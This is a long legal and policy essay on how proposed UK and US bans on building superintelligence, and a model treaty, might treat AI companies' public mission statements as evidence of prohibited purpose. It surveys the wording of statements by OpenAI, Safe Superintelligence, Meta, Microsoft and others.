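# Corporate mission statements about AGI and superintelligence as evidence of prohibited purpose

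## What a ban on building superintelligence would ask a court to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Several AI companies publicly state that they aim to build one or the other. They do so in mission statements, which here include charters, founding announcements and posts that executives write on the company's behalf. Since October 2025, campaigners and legislators have drafted texts that would prohibit building superintelligence, and two of those texts reached national legislatures as bills in September 2026. If either became law, a mission statement might become evidence of a prohibited purpose, meaning an aim that makes an activity unlawful. No court has yet applied a superintelligence ban, so any prediction about how a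 judge would treat such a statement is an inference from other areas of law.

Suppose a company announces on its website that it will build superintelligence, and a ban takes effect a year later. The company keeps training larger models but makes no further announcements, and a prosecutor charges it with working towards a banned system. The announcement cannot itself be the crime because it came before the ban, but the prosecutor offers it as evidence of what the later training was for. The company could reply that it wrote the post to attract engineers, that it used "superintelligence" to mean something much more modest than the system in the statute, or that its plans have since changed.

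A court would first have to decide whether purpose is part of the offence. The announcement hardly matters if the crime is training a model above a certain size without permission, but it might be the prosecutor's best evidence if the crime is *trying* to build superintelligence. The existing drafts fall at different points between these two. A judge would then have to decide whether the jury may see the announcement, and the jury would have to decide what it meant.

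### Four texts and their definitions

The earliest of these proposals is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Statement is an open letter that creates no offence or penalty, so no prosecutor could charge anyone under it. Its premise is that many leading AI companies "have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade", but a criminal court could not simply assume that a company had that goal.

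The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is a complete draft criminal statute. ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons in September 2026. Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system by the damage it could do, without comparing its intelligence with a person's. An ASI system is an AI system that could seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they carry out their functions.

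The wording of the bill Sobel introduced seems close to that of ControlAI's draft. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The offences may still differ, and a court would apply whatever Parliament finally enacted, so a close reading of ControlAI's clauses holds only for those clauses.

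The bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, which a backbencher sponsors without the government's support, and such bills rarely pass. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, written before that date, called the bill unlikely to get much further.

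In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their description of the banned systems changed between the two dates. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The release on introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Dropping "match" removed the clearest ground for treating a plan to build AGI as a plan to build the banned system. Under both versions, a system also counts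 if it is capable enough to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

These are sponsors' summaries, but a judge would read the statutory text, which is now public as Senate bill S. 5493. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes a part of it that the summaries leave vague. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system showing a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's capacity to deceive humans or modify its own functions.

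The bill "remains in committee", according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It faced long odds from the start in a Republican-controlled Congress, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November, Casar was already describing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

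The last text is a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". States that joined would promise not to develop or deploy such a system, or to "seek to" do so. The drafters offer it as an illustration and disclaim expertise in international law.

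### Section 7 of the UK draft, step by step

ControlAI's draft sets out its two offences of developing superintelligence in section 7(1). Under paragraph (a), a person commits a crime by intentionally engaging in "activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of, an ASI system". The prosecutor therefore has to prove that the defendant carried out an activity, that it was intentional, and that it was designed to develop an ASI system or help develop one. The first two are easy to prove against a company that trains large models, because a months-long training project is plainly deliberate. The argument would be about "designed to", which the draft does not define, and the announcement in the example would be relevant to that.

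Under section 7(2), the prosecutor can avoid most of that argument. Activities designed to facilitate ASI include activities "designed to produce a material improvement in an ASI precursor skill". Section 5 requires the Home Secretary to specify four such skills by regulation: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. In each case the system must be able to act without meaningful human direction. Suppose a company that has never mentioned superintelligence trains a model to break into networks on its own, for customers who want to test their defences. If it designed the training to make the model materially better at this, section 7(2) treats the work as designed to facilitate ASI. The prosecutor still has to prove a purpose, but only the much narrower one of improving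 that skill, and an internal product plan would be better evidence of it than a mission statement.

Section 7(2) also covers what the draft calls ASI precursor accelerants, which section 14 makes it a separate offence to pursue intentionally. Section 6 defines an accelerant as a "technological or scientific objective" that, if achieved, would make ASI significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must specify automated AI research and development as an accelerant. This means getting AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research with material autonomy. A system has that autonomy when it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Defining a banned activity as an objective is slightly odd drafting, and it means a court could not apply section 14 without asking what the research was for. A published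 roadmap that includes automated research would bear on that question more closely than a general ambition to build superintelligence would.

The other offence, in section 7(1)(b), does not require proof of purpose. It covers activities carried out "with reckless disregard to the risk" of developing an ASI system or facilitating its development. Under section 8, there must have been a substantial risk, and the defendant must have failed to give it due consideration, or gone ahead regardless, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. The draft presumes a substantial risk if the defendant's work materially improved a precursor skill. Failure to take the precautions that regulations prescribe is enough to establish recklessness if the failure bears on the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary.

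A mission statement could still matter to a charge of recklessness, because it could show what the company foresaw even if the jury thought the company had no settled aim. Under section 8(4), the court must consider how foreseeable the risk was on the information the defendant had. A company that has told the public it expects to reach superintelligence within a few years would have trouble arguing that it never considered the possibility.

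Section 7(3) removes three defences to the intentional offence. It is no defence that the activities "were intended to produce benefits of any kind", that the defendant worked under voluntary codes or commitments meant to limit the risk, or that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes. Many companies promise that their superintelligence will be safe and benefit everyone, but under this clause neither that promise nor a voluntary safety policy is a defence. The third exclusion would apply to a large firm whose superintelligence team is a small part of its research.

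Section 7(3) stops a defendant from arguing that it was building ASI for good ends, but not from arguing that it was never building ASI. A company could still cite its statements about medicine and scientific discovery as evidence that its training was designed for something else, because that bears on whether the prosecutor has proved the offence. For the recklessness offence, section 8(4) requires the court to weigh extra precautions that the defendant took, including work on preventing ASI, but not precautions designed to manage the risks of an ASI system once it exists.

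An individual convicted under section 7 or section 14 could face life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Section 22 extends liability to individuals who take part in a company's offence, and gives them a defence only if they can show, among other things, that they "could not reasonably have known" they were contributing to an offence. An engineer at the company in the example would find that hard to show, because the company had put its goal on its website.

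The announcement might have its largest effect before trial. Section 25 lets the Home Secretary send inspectors to premises on reasonable grounds to suspect an offence under section 7 or section 14. Section 26 allows an order to stop work on a reasonable belief that someone is likely to break the law and that the activity risks contributing to ASI. Reasonable suspicion is far easier to establish than guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It seems that a public promise to build ASI, from a company with the computers to attempt it, could well be enough to establish reasonable suspicion.

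### Attempts in the US bill, and the treaty's presumption

The US sponsors' summary lists penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. Individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The word "attempts" is important because federal law has no general crime of attempt, so prosecutors can charge one only where a statute provides for it. In American criminal law, an attempt normally requires an intent to commit the offence and a substantial step towards committing it.

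If a ban covers attempts to build superintelligence, a court would have to decide what the company intended to build. Before the banned system exists, there are only data centres, engineers and a training run, and a company that wanted only a better customer-service model might have all of these too. They amount to an attempt only if the company intended to build superintelligence. So the earlier a prosecutor steps in, the more the case depends on proof of what the company was trying to do.

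Prosecutors might be able to avoid the question of purpose. Reason objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and Tom's Guide also describes prison terms for certain company decision-makers who violate the law recklessly. The ban on precursor characteristics depends on what a system can do, so developing, possessing, funding or deploying a model that can automate AI research would be illegal whatever its maker intended. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' present models, because the sponsors themselves said in September that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Tom's Guide reads the bill more mildly, saying it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. If Reason is right, a prosecutor would rarely need a mission statement, and a company would face more legal risk from claims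 about its models' capabilities than from statements of its goals.

Article II of MIRI's treaty provides that AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if the treaty's international agency has not explicitly authorised it and it breaks the limits in Article IV, which sets thresholds by the total number of computing operations used in training. An inspector can check both conditions without reading the developer's public statements. A developer who exceeded the limit to model the weather would be in the same position as one who exceeded it to build superintelligence. According to the commentary on If Anyone Builds It, the treaty presumes this aim because it has to prevent people from making superintelligence by accident, and nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

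The presumption is written for states, and each state would need its own criminal law to carry it out. In the United States, *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) would be an obstacle. The Supreme Court threw out a murder conviction in that case because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. Where intent is part of a crime, the prosecution has to prove it. Congress could achieve the same result by making unauthorised training above the limit an offence regardless of the developer's aims, which would make mission statements almost irrelevant to the case.

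### The ordinary rules of evidence

No clause of the UK draft lists public statements as evidence, though the draft does name other kinds of evidence. Section 13 allows regulations to treat test results and thresholds as evidence that a precursor skill has improved. Section 12 requires designated suppliers of computing power to record what each customer wants it for, as far as they know. Section 38 comes closest to covering a company's declared goals. It mentions funding decisions and the "setting or approval of technical objectives", but it concerns where an offence took place, specifically whether a defendant directed work inside the United Kingdom.

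The US sponsors claimed in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, that their bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". They were referring to the companies' earlier promises to stop or pause development if it became unsafe. The phrase is political, and the release does not connect it to any rule about proof.

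A court would therefore fall back on the general law of evidence, which distinguishes two easily confused kinds of admission. An *evidentiary admission* is a party's own statement that the other side uses against it at trial, and the party can still explain or contradict it. For example, the prosecutor reads out "we will build superintelligence", and the chief executive then testifies that the company dropped the plan. A *judicial admission* is a formal concession in the lawsuit that settles the point for that case. For example, the company's lawyers agree in writing that it trained the model named in the indictment, so nobody has to prove it. A website post can only be an evidentiary admission, so even a blunt announcement would leave the company's purpose open to argument.

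*Hearsay* is an out-of-court statement offered in court to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. A newspaper article claiming that the company wants superintelligence would be hearsay if the prosecutor offered it to prove that the company does. The company's own announcement would not be hearsay under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which exclude a party's statement from the definition when its opponent offers it. English criminal courts reach a similar result through older rules on confessions and agents' admissions, which the Criminal Justice Act 2003 preserved. The American rule does not cover statements a party offers on its own behalf, so a company that wanted to show the jury its own reassuring posts would need an exception, such as the one for statements of a speaker's present intent.

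*Puffery* is a claim too vague or boastful for a reasonable person to rely on as fact or promise. An example is "the most exciting AI lab on Earth", whereas "we will finish training by June" is probably too specific to count. Courts developed the idea mainly in disputes over advertising, sales and investments, where the complaint is that someone believed the claim.

*Objective intent* is purpose that a court or regulator infers from outward signs such as claims, advertising and design, not from anyone's private thoughts. If a shop sells a herbal tea with a label promising to cure cancer, a regulator can treat the tea as a medicine even if the shopkeeper privately regards it as a pleasant drink. If a court read the phrase "designed to" in section 7 of the UK draft objectively, it would weigh the announcement alongside the training plans and chip orders, and the chief executive's private doubts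 about succeeding would count for little. If the court took the phrase to mean what the people in charge really intended to make, the announcement would only be a clue to their state of mind, and testimony that nobody at the company took it seriously could defeat the charge if the jury believed it.

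## What AI companies have said about AGI and superintelligence

The imaginary company in the last section promised on its website to build superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence Inc., a real start-up, has published a statement almost as direct. Most other AI companies have used less direct language, and some have changed it several times, so a prosecutor would have to specify which text she was relying on, who wrote it and when.

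How much a mission statement reveals about a company's purpose depends largely on its verb. A company that says it will *build* AGI is describing its own work. One that promises to *ensure* that AGI benefits people could in principle do so without building anything, for example by lobbying for good laws or lending its safety researchers to another laboratory. A company that says it is *preparing for* AGI may expect somebody else to build it. The system the company names also matters, because the UK and US bills target superintelligence, and on most definitions AGI falls short of that.

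### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory. The Charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this test is economic, a system that did accounts, contracts and programming better than people might well pass it even if it wrote poetry badly.

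"Ensure" is a fairly weak verb, but in the next sentence OpenAI says it "will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", though it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. Further down, OpenAI explains that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The company would therefore struggle to argue, based on the word "ensure", that it only ever meant to safeguard AGI built by others.

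In the best-known passage, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

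A defence lawyer could cite this promise to show that OpenAI cared more about AGI arriving safely than about building it. But OpenAI could only promise to stop competing if it was already competing, so the passage also confirms that it was trying to build AGI itself.

From the start, outsiders read the Charter as a plan to build AGI. On 10 April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described OpenAI's mission as "developing" AGI and left out the word "ensure". Later that month, in testimony to Congress on OpenAI's behalf, Clark (2018) supplied the Charter and said that it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission". The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, including the definition of AGI and the promise to assist a rival.

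OpenAI has used other wordings on other pages. The title of *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggests preparation, but OpenAI wrote there that it often has to advance safety and capabilities together, because its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. On that view, preparing for AGI involves building more capable AI. By April 2024, OpenAI's company page *Our vision for the future of AGI* included the sentence "We are building safe and beneficial AGI", in the present tense and without "attempt". On that page, OpenAI also defines AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the test of economic value and sounds closer to superintelligence.

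### Nine years of tax filings

As a non-profit, OpenAI had to describe its mission each year on Form 990, the public return that tax-exempt organisations file with the US Internal Revenue Service. The Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) collects the wording from the filings for 2016 to 2024.

From 2016 to 2020, OpenAI's stated goals were to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity and to "help the world build safe AI technology". In its filing for 2021, OpenAI changed its mission to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity. It kept "build" for 2022 and 2023 and added that the AI would "safely" benefit humanity. In its filing for 2024, released in November 2025, OpenAI shortened its mission statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

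The headline figure of six changes seems to be one too many, since Gioino reprints six wordings, which makes five changes. She also writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but in her list it appears only for 2022 and 2023. Her main point still holds, because all the earlier filings mention safe AI technology and the 2024 filing is the first with no reference to safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, thinks it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it.

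For a charge of building superintelligence, OpenAI's change of verb from "build" to "ensure" probably matters more than the loss of "safely". Under ControlAI's UK draft, a promise of safety would be no defence to the intentional offence. The new verb removed the plainest statement in OpenAI's filings that it was making the system itself. But in a passage that Gioino quotes, the company wrote that it planned to achieve the newer mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world".

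### Altman's posts, from 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began to describe superintelligence as the company's next aim. In *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog that January, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". In *The Gentle Singularity*, that June, he described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

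In the same June post, Altman also wrote that "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence", as quoted in TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’*. This sentence would help a defence lawyer more, because a forecast about humanity is weaker evidence of what one company intends.

By April 2026 Altman was warier of the subject. That month he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Then, on 26 April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contains "AGI" twice, although it is longer than the Charter, which contains the term twelve times.

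Journalists disagreed about what this meant. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) judged that OpenAI had "rhetorically defused" AGI, and TechRadar thought talk of deploying AI more broadly had replaced it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* instead identified the question of who will hold power over superintelligence as the central premise.

The Decoder's reading fits the text better, and the number of times "AGI" appears is a poor guide to the text's meaning. One of the two remaining uses of "AGI" is in the mission, which Altman restates as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The other is where he expects that, before going further, OpenAI will at times collaborate with "other AGI efforts", a phrase that only makes sense if OpenAI is an AGI effort too. He also describes one possible future in which a handful of companies are "using and controlling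 superintelligence", says OpenAI's own goal is to get "truly general AI" to as many people as it can, and defends buying "huge amounts of compute" while revenue is relatively small. Still, Altman never writes in *Our principles* that OpenAI will build AGI or superintelligence, so a prosecutor would have to infer it.

The promise to assist a rival is missing from the new document, and Euronews concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion may go too far, because Altman does not mention the promise or the Charter, and the Charter was still online four months later. His silence is a little odd, since he promises that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change.

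OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, a page from June 2026, predicts that within a few years the speed of progress will depend mainly on "AI doing AI research". This prediction might interest a prosecutor more than anything in *Our principles*, because automated AI research is a specified accelerant in ControlAI's draft and the first precursor characteristic in the US bill. But OpenAI describes systems that test ideas and find mistakes "alongside" its researchers, and the UK draft covers only AI that carries out research with material autonomy.

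OpenAI's leaders gave different accounts of AGI within days of each other. When the company released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the release as the moment AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he added, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Days earlier, Altman had told a podcast that AGI was at best "a very poorly defined term", and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", as Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reported. If Brockman is right, OpenAI has already built the AGI it promised, and only its statements about superintelligence describe something it has yet to build.

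### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and his co-founders Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) on 19 June 2024 in a short statement on a "bare-bones website" (Fortune, 2024). They described a laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", which they called "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

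SSI has left less room than any other company for another explanation of why it trains models. Meta might train a large model for advertising or for a chatbot, but SSI has told the public that it works only on superintelligence, so any model it trains is presumably a step towards that. The word "safe" describes the kind of superintelligence the founders want and does not imply a less capable system. They did not define superintelligence, however, so a court would need other evidence of what they meant by it.

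SSI has kept to this wording. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report published that August, noted that the company's website had long carried only a brief mission statement and a job application link. SSI had published no research and had no product, yet investors had valued it at $32 billion in 2025. Since the mission statement was nearly all that SSI had said in public, the company may find it hard to claim that nobody was meant to take it seriously.

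SSI has shown some signs of softening its position. Its founders called it a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it would build superintelligence without first selling lesser products. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said the company might change this plan, partly because people may need to see powerful AI in use to understand it.

In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA invested in SSI and gave it access to enough hardware to increase its computing power about tenfold. Their announcement, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), repeats the "straight-shot" description and the line about one goal and one product. But it also describes SSI's research as a route to "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", a much vaguer phrase that could apply to a very good chatbot.

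A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that an investor in SSI predicted the company would launch its first language model within days. Selling a language model would give SSI a product other than superintelligence, unless it regarded the model as an early version of superintelligence.

### Meta and "personal superintelligence"

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created a department called Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and told staff in a memo that superintelligence was coming into sight. Around this time, Meta hired a new team of researchers and began to favour proprietary models that it could charge for, according to Jewish World Review. A court could not tell from the department's name alone whether its staff are building superintelligence, studying it, or working on ordinary products.

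In his open letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". He said Meta's vision was to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone", which could mean distributing a system that another company had made. But by the end of the letter he wrote that Meta "believes strongly in building" it and had the resources and expertise for the infrastructure.

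It is unclear how much "personal" changes the meaning of "superintelligence". Zuckerberg described an assistant that knows its user well and helps that person create things, have adventures and be a better friend, but he did not define superintelligence in the letter. Meta defines it as AI that teaches itself and surpasses human cognition, according to CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg touts the potential of "personal superintelligence"*. If that is what Meta means, "personal" describes who will use the system and gives little indication of how capable it will be.

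Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Its most direct sentence is "Meta is the company primarily focused on building personal superintelligence for everyone". PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 55 uses of "superintelligence" in the essay, but 12 of "personal superintelligence". PPC Land also observed that he wrote "we" when stating the company's intentions and "I" when giving contestable opinions. Meta published the essay in its newsroom in eight languages, so it would be hard to dismiss as just Zuckerberg's personal opinion.

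The essay supports both a modest and an alarming reading of "superintelligence". Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, took "personal superintelligence" to mean an assistant that works around the clock in every part of life, and called this a more domestic vision than other laboratories offer. Zuckerberg's examples include an agent that monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter.

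But he also expects people to use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within a few years. He imagines one person with a "cybersecurity superintelligence", who could probably break into almost any technical system. He also lists keeping humanity in control of superintelligence among the concerns Meta is focused on, and that concern would not apply to a recipe planner.

PPC Land found no named model or launch date in Zuckerberg's essay, so he did not connect the word "superintelligence" to a particular system Meta was training. On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that others can download and run. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that he said Meta would resume such releases now that Meta Superintelligence Labs was up and running. To show that a particular training run was aimed at superintelligence, a prosecutor would need more specific evidence than the essay, such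 as the plans for that run.

### Other companies, including some that avoid the word

Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of its AI division, wrote that Microsoft was working towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays in the service of people. He contrasted this with an unbounded, highly autonomous system, and named medicine as one field where Microsoft would pursue humanist superintelligence. The term seems to describe a more limited system than SSI's "safe" superintelligence, which SSI's founders still wanted to be as capable as possible. Microsoft could argue that it had said it intended not to build the system described in the bills.

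Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He described a final stage in which AI improves itself and surpasses people in every area. Few executives of large companies have come closer to describing what the bills would prohibit, though an American or British prosecutor might have little chance of getting Alibaba into court.

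Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, gives its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. This is a direct statement of intent to build, but "AI" is broad enough to include spam filters. The laboratory's researchers were more specific in an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, where they considered systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought it plausible that developers could build such systems by 2030. Planning for these systems suggests that the laboratory takes the prospect seriously, but a safety paper is weaker evidence of an intention to build them than a product roadmap would be.

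Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its mission as ensuring that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. Someone could pursue that mission without building AI, although Anthropic does build it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he dislikes the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

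A system like that would exceed human performance across many domains whatever Anthropic called it, so avoiding the word "superintelligence" might not help the company much. More recently, Amodei has written about slowing down. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared in September 2026, and a second part listed five things that AI legislation should include.

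Elon Musk's xAI launched in July 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the true nature of the universe, which doesn't mention AGI. Musk said that month that the company aimed to build a good AGI in order to understand the universe. A prosecutor trying to prove xAI's purpose would probably do better with Musk's remarks than with the official mission alone.

### The statements in order of directness

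The table lists the statements from most to least direct, based only on how plainly each company says it will build the system itself. Statements about AGI therefore appear among those about superintelligence.

| How direct | Company, form and date | System named | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building it is the company's only purpose | SSI, company name and founding statement, 2024; SSI and NVIDIA repeated the wording in 2026 | Safe superintelligence | "one goal and one product" |
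| The company says it is building it | Meta, Zuckerberg's essay, August 2026 | Personal superintelligence | "primarily focused on building" |
| The company says it is building it | OpenAI, web page, 2024 | AGI | "We are building" |
| The company says building it is its mission | OpenAI, tax filings for 2021 to 2023, which Gioino reprints | General-purpose AI | "build" |
| The company says it is aiming for it | Alibaba, Wu's speech, September 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | The ultimate goal |
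| The company says it is aiming for it | OpenAI, Altman's personal blog, January 2025 | Superintelligence | "turn our aim" |
| The company says it is aiming for a limited version | Microsoft, team name and Suleyman's post, November 2025 | Humanist superintelligence | Working towards it |
| The company will try, but would accept others succeeding | OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | AGI | "attempt to directly build" |
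| The company names a good outcome without saying who will build the system | OpenAI, Altman's principles, April 2026 | AGI | "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" |
| The company names a good outcome without saying who will build the system | Anthropic, mission statement | Transformative AI | Ensuring a safe transition |
| The official mission names no particular advanced system | Google DeepMind, mission statement | AI | Building it responsibly |
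| The official mission names no AI system at all | xAI, founding announcement, 2023 | None | Understanding the universe |

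## The view that the statements are admissions of purpose

The simplest way to use these statements in court would be to take them at face value. SSI's founders wrote that they had one goal and one product, and nobody is better placed to know what their company is for. On this view, a prosecutor could start with SSI's website as evidence that the company trains models in order to reach superintelligence.

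Campaigners already treat the companies' statements as admissions of purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, moves from the companies' "stated goal" to a call for prohibition and does not address whether the companies mean it. The US bill's sponsors speak of holding the laboratories "to their words", but they are referring to promises to stop. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, for example, quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" of AI that it could not operate safely. Such a promise would help to prove recklessness, because a company that makes it evidently thinks its models might become too dangerous.

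The argument is strongest when a company has stated the same purpose in several kinds of documents. OpenAI has written about building AGI, or general-purpose AI, in its Charter, in its tax filings and on its website. An officer signs each tax filing, a Form 990, under penalty of perjury, so its wording is hard to dismiss as marketing. Those documents are about AGI, so under a ban on superintelligence a prosecutor would also need Altman's posts from 2025. Together, the documents and posts show a company describing the same project for years.

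The companies also had reasons to describe their goals accurately. Investors put billions of dollars into SSI before it had a product, and engineers chose to work there, presumably because they believed what the founders had written. If the founders now testified that they never meant to build superintelligence, they would be admitting that they had misled their investors, and a jury might find the original statements easier to believe.

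### How a statement reaches an American jury

Suppose Congress has banned attempts to build superintelligence, and a prosecutor has charged OpenAI with violating the ban. She wants to use as evidence a sentence Altman wrote in January 2025, which said that OpenAI was turning its aim towards superintelligence. She first has to show that the sentence is relevant. This is easy, because the Federal Rules of Evidence only require it to make a fact that matters to the case slightly more or less probable.

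OpenAI's lawyers would then object that the post is hearsay. The answer is Rule 801(d)(2), on statements by an opposing party. As Kelson (2020) explains, common-law courts generally admitted a party's own statements against it, and the Federal Rules continued the practice from 1975 in five circumstances. One concerns conspirators. The other four, which appear in the American Association for Justice's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*, cover:

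- statements the party made itself, in an individual or representative capacity
- statements it adopted or showed that it believed
- statements by someone it authorised to speak on the subject
- statements by its agent or employee, on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while the relationship lasted

A company can only speak through people, so courts use the law of agency to decide whose words count as the company's, according to an Indiana University summary of the hearsay rules. The Charter and Zuckerberg's essay in Meta's newsroom would clearly count. Altman published his post on a personal blog, but it would probably be admitted under the provision for employees' statements, because deciding what OpenAI aims at is part of a chief executive's job. A junior engineer's post about OpenAI's strategy would be more doubtful, because setting strategy is not part of her job.

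Whether a statement counts as a company's own also depends on when the speaker made it. Jack Clark testified to Congress in 2018 as OpenAI's representative. He later co-founded Anthropic, and his statements about building AI since then are not OpenAI's.

Courts admit these statements because a party cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and it is free to explain what it meant. For the same reason, a statement is admissible even if the speaker lacked first-hand knowledge or the statement was not against the speaker's interest at the time. OpenAI therefore could not exclude Altman's January 2025 post by arguing that he was proudly describing work that was lawful when he wrote it.

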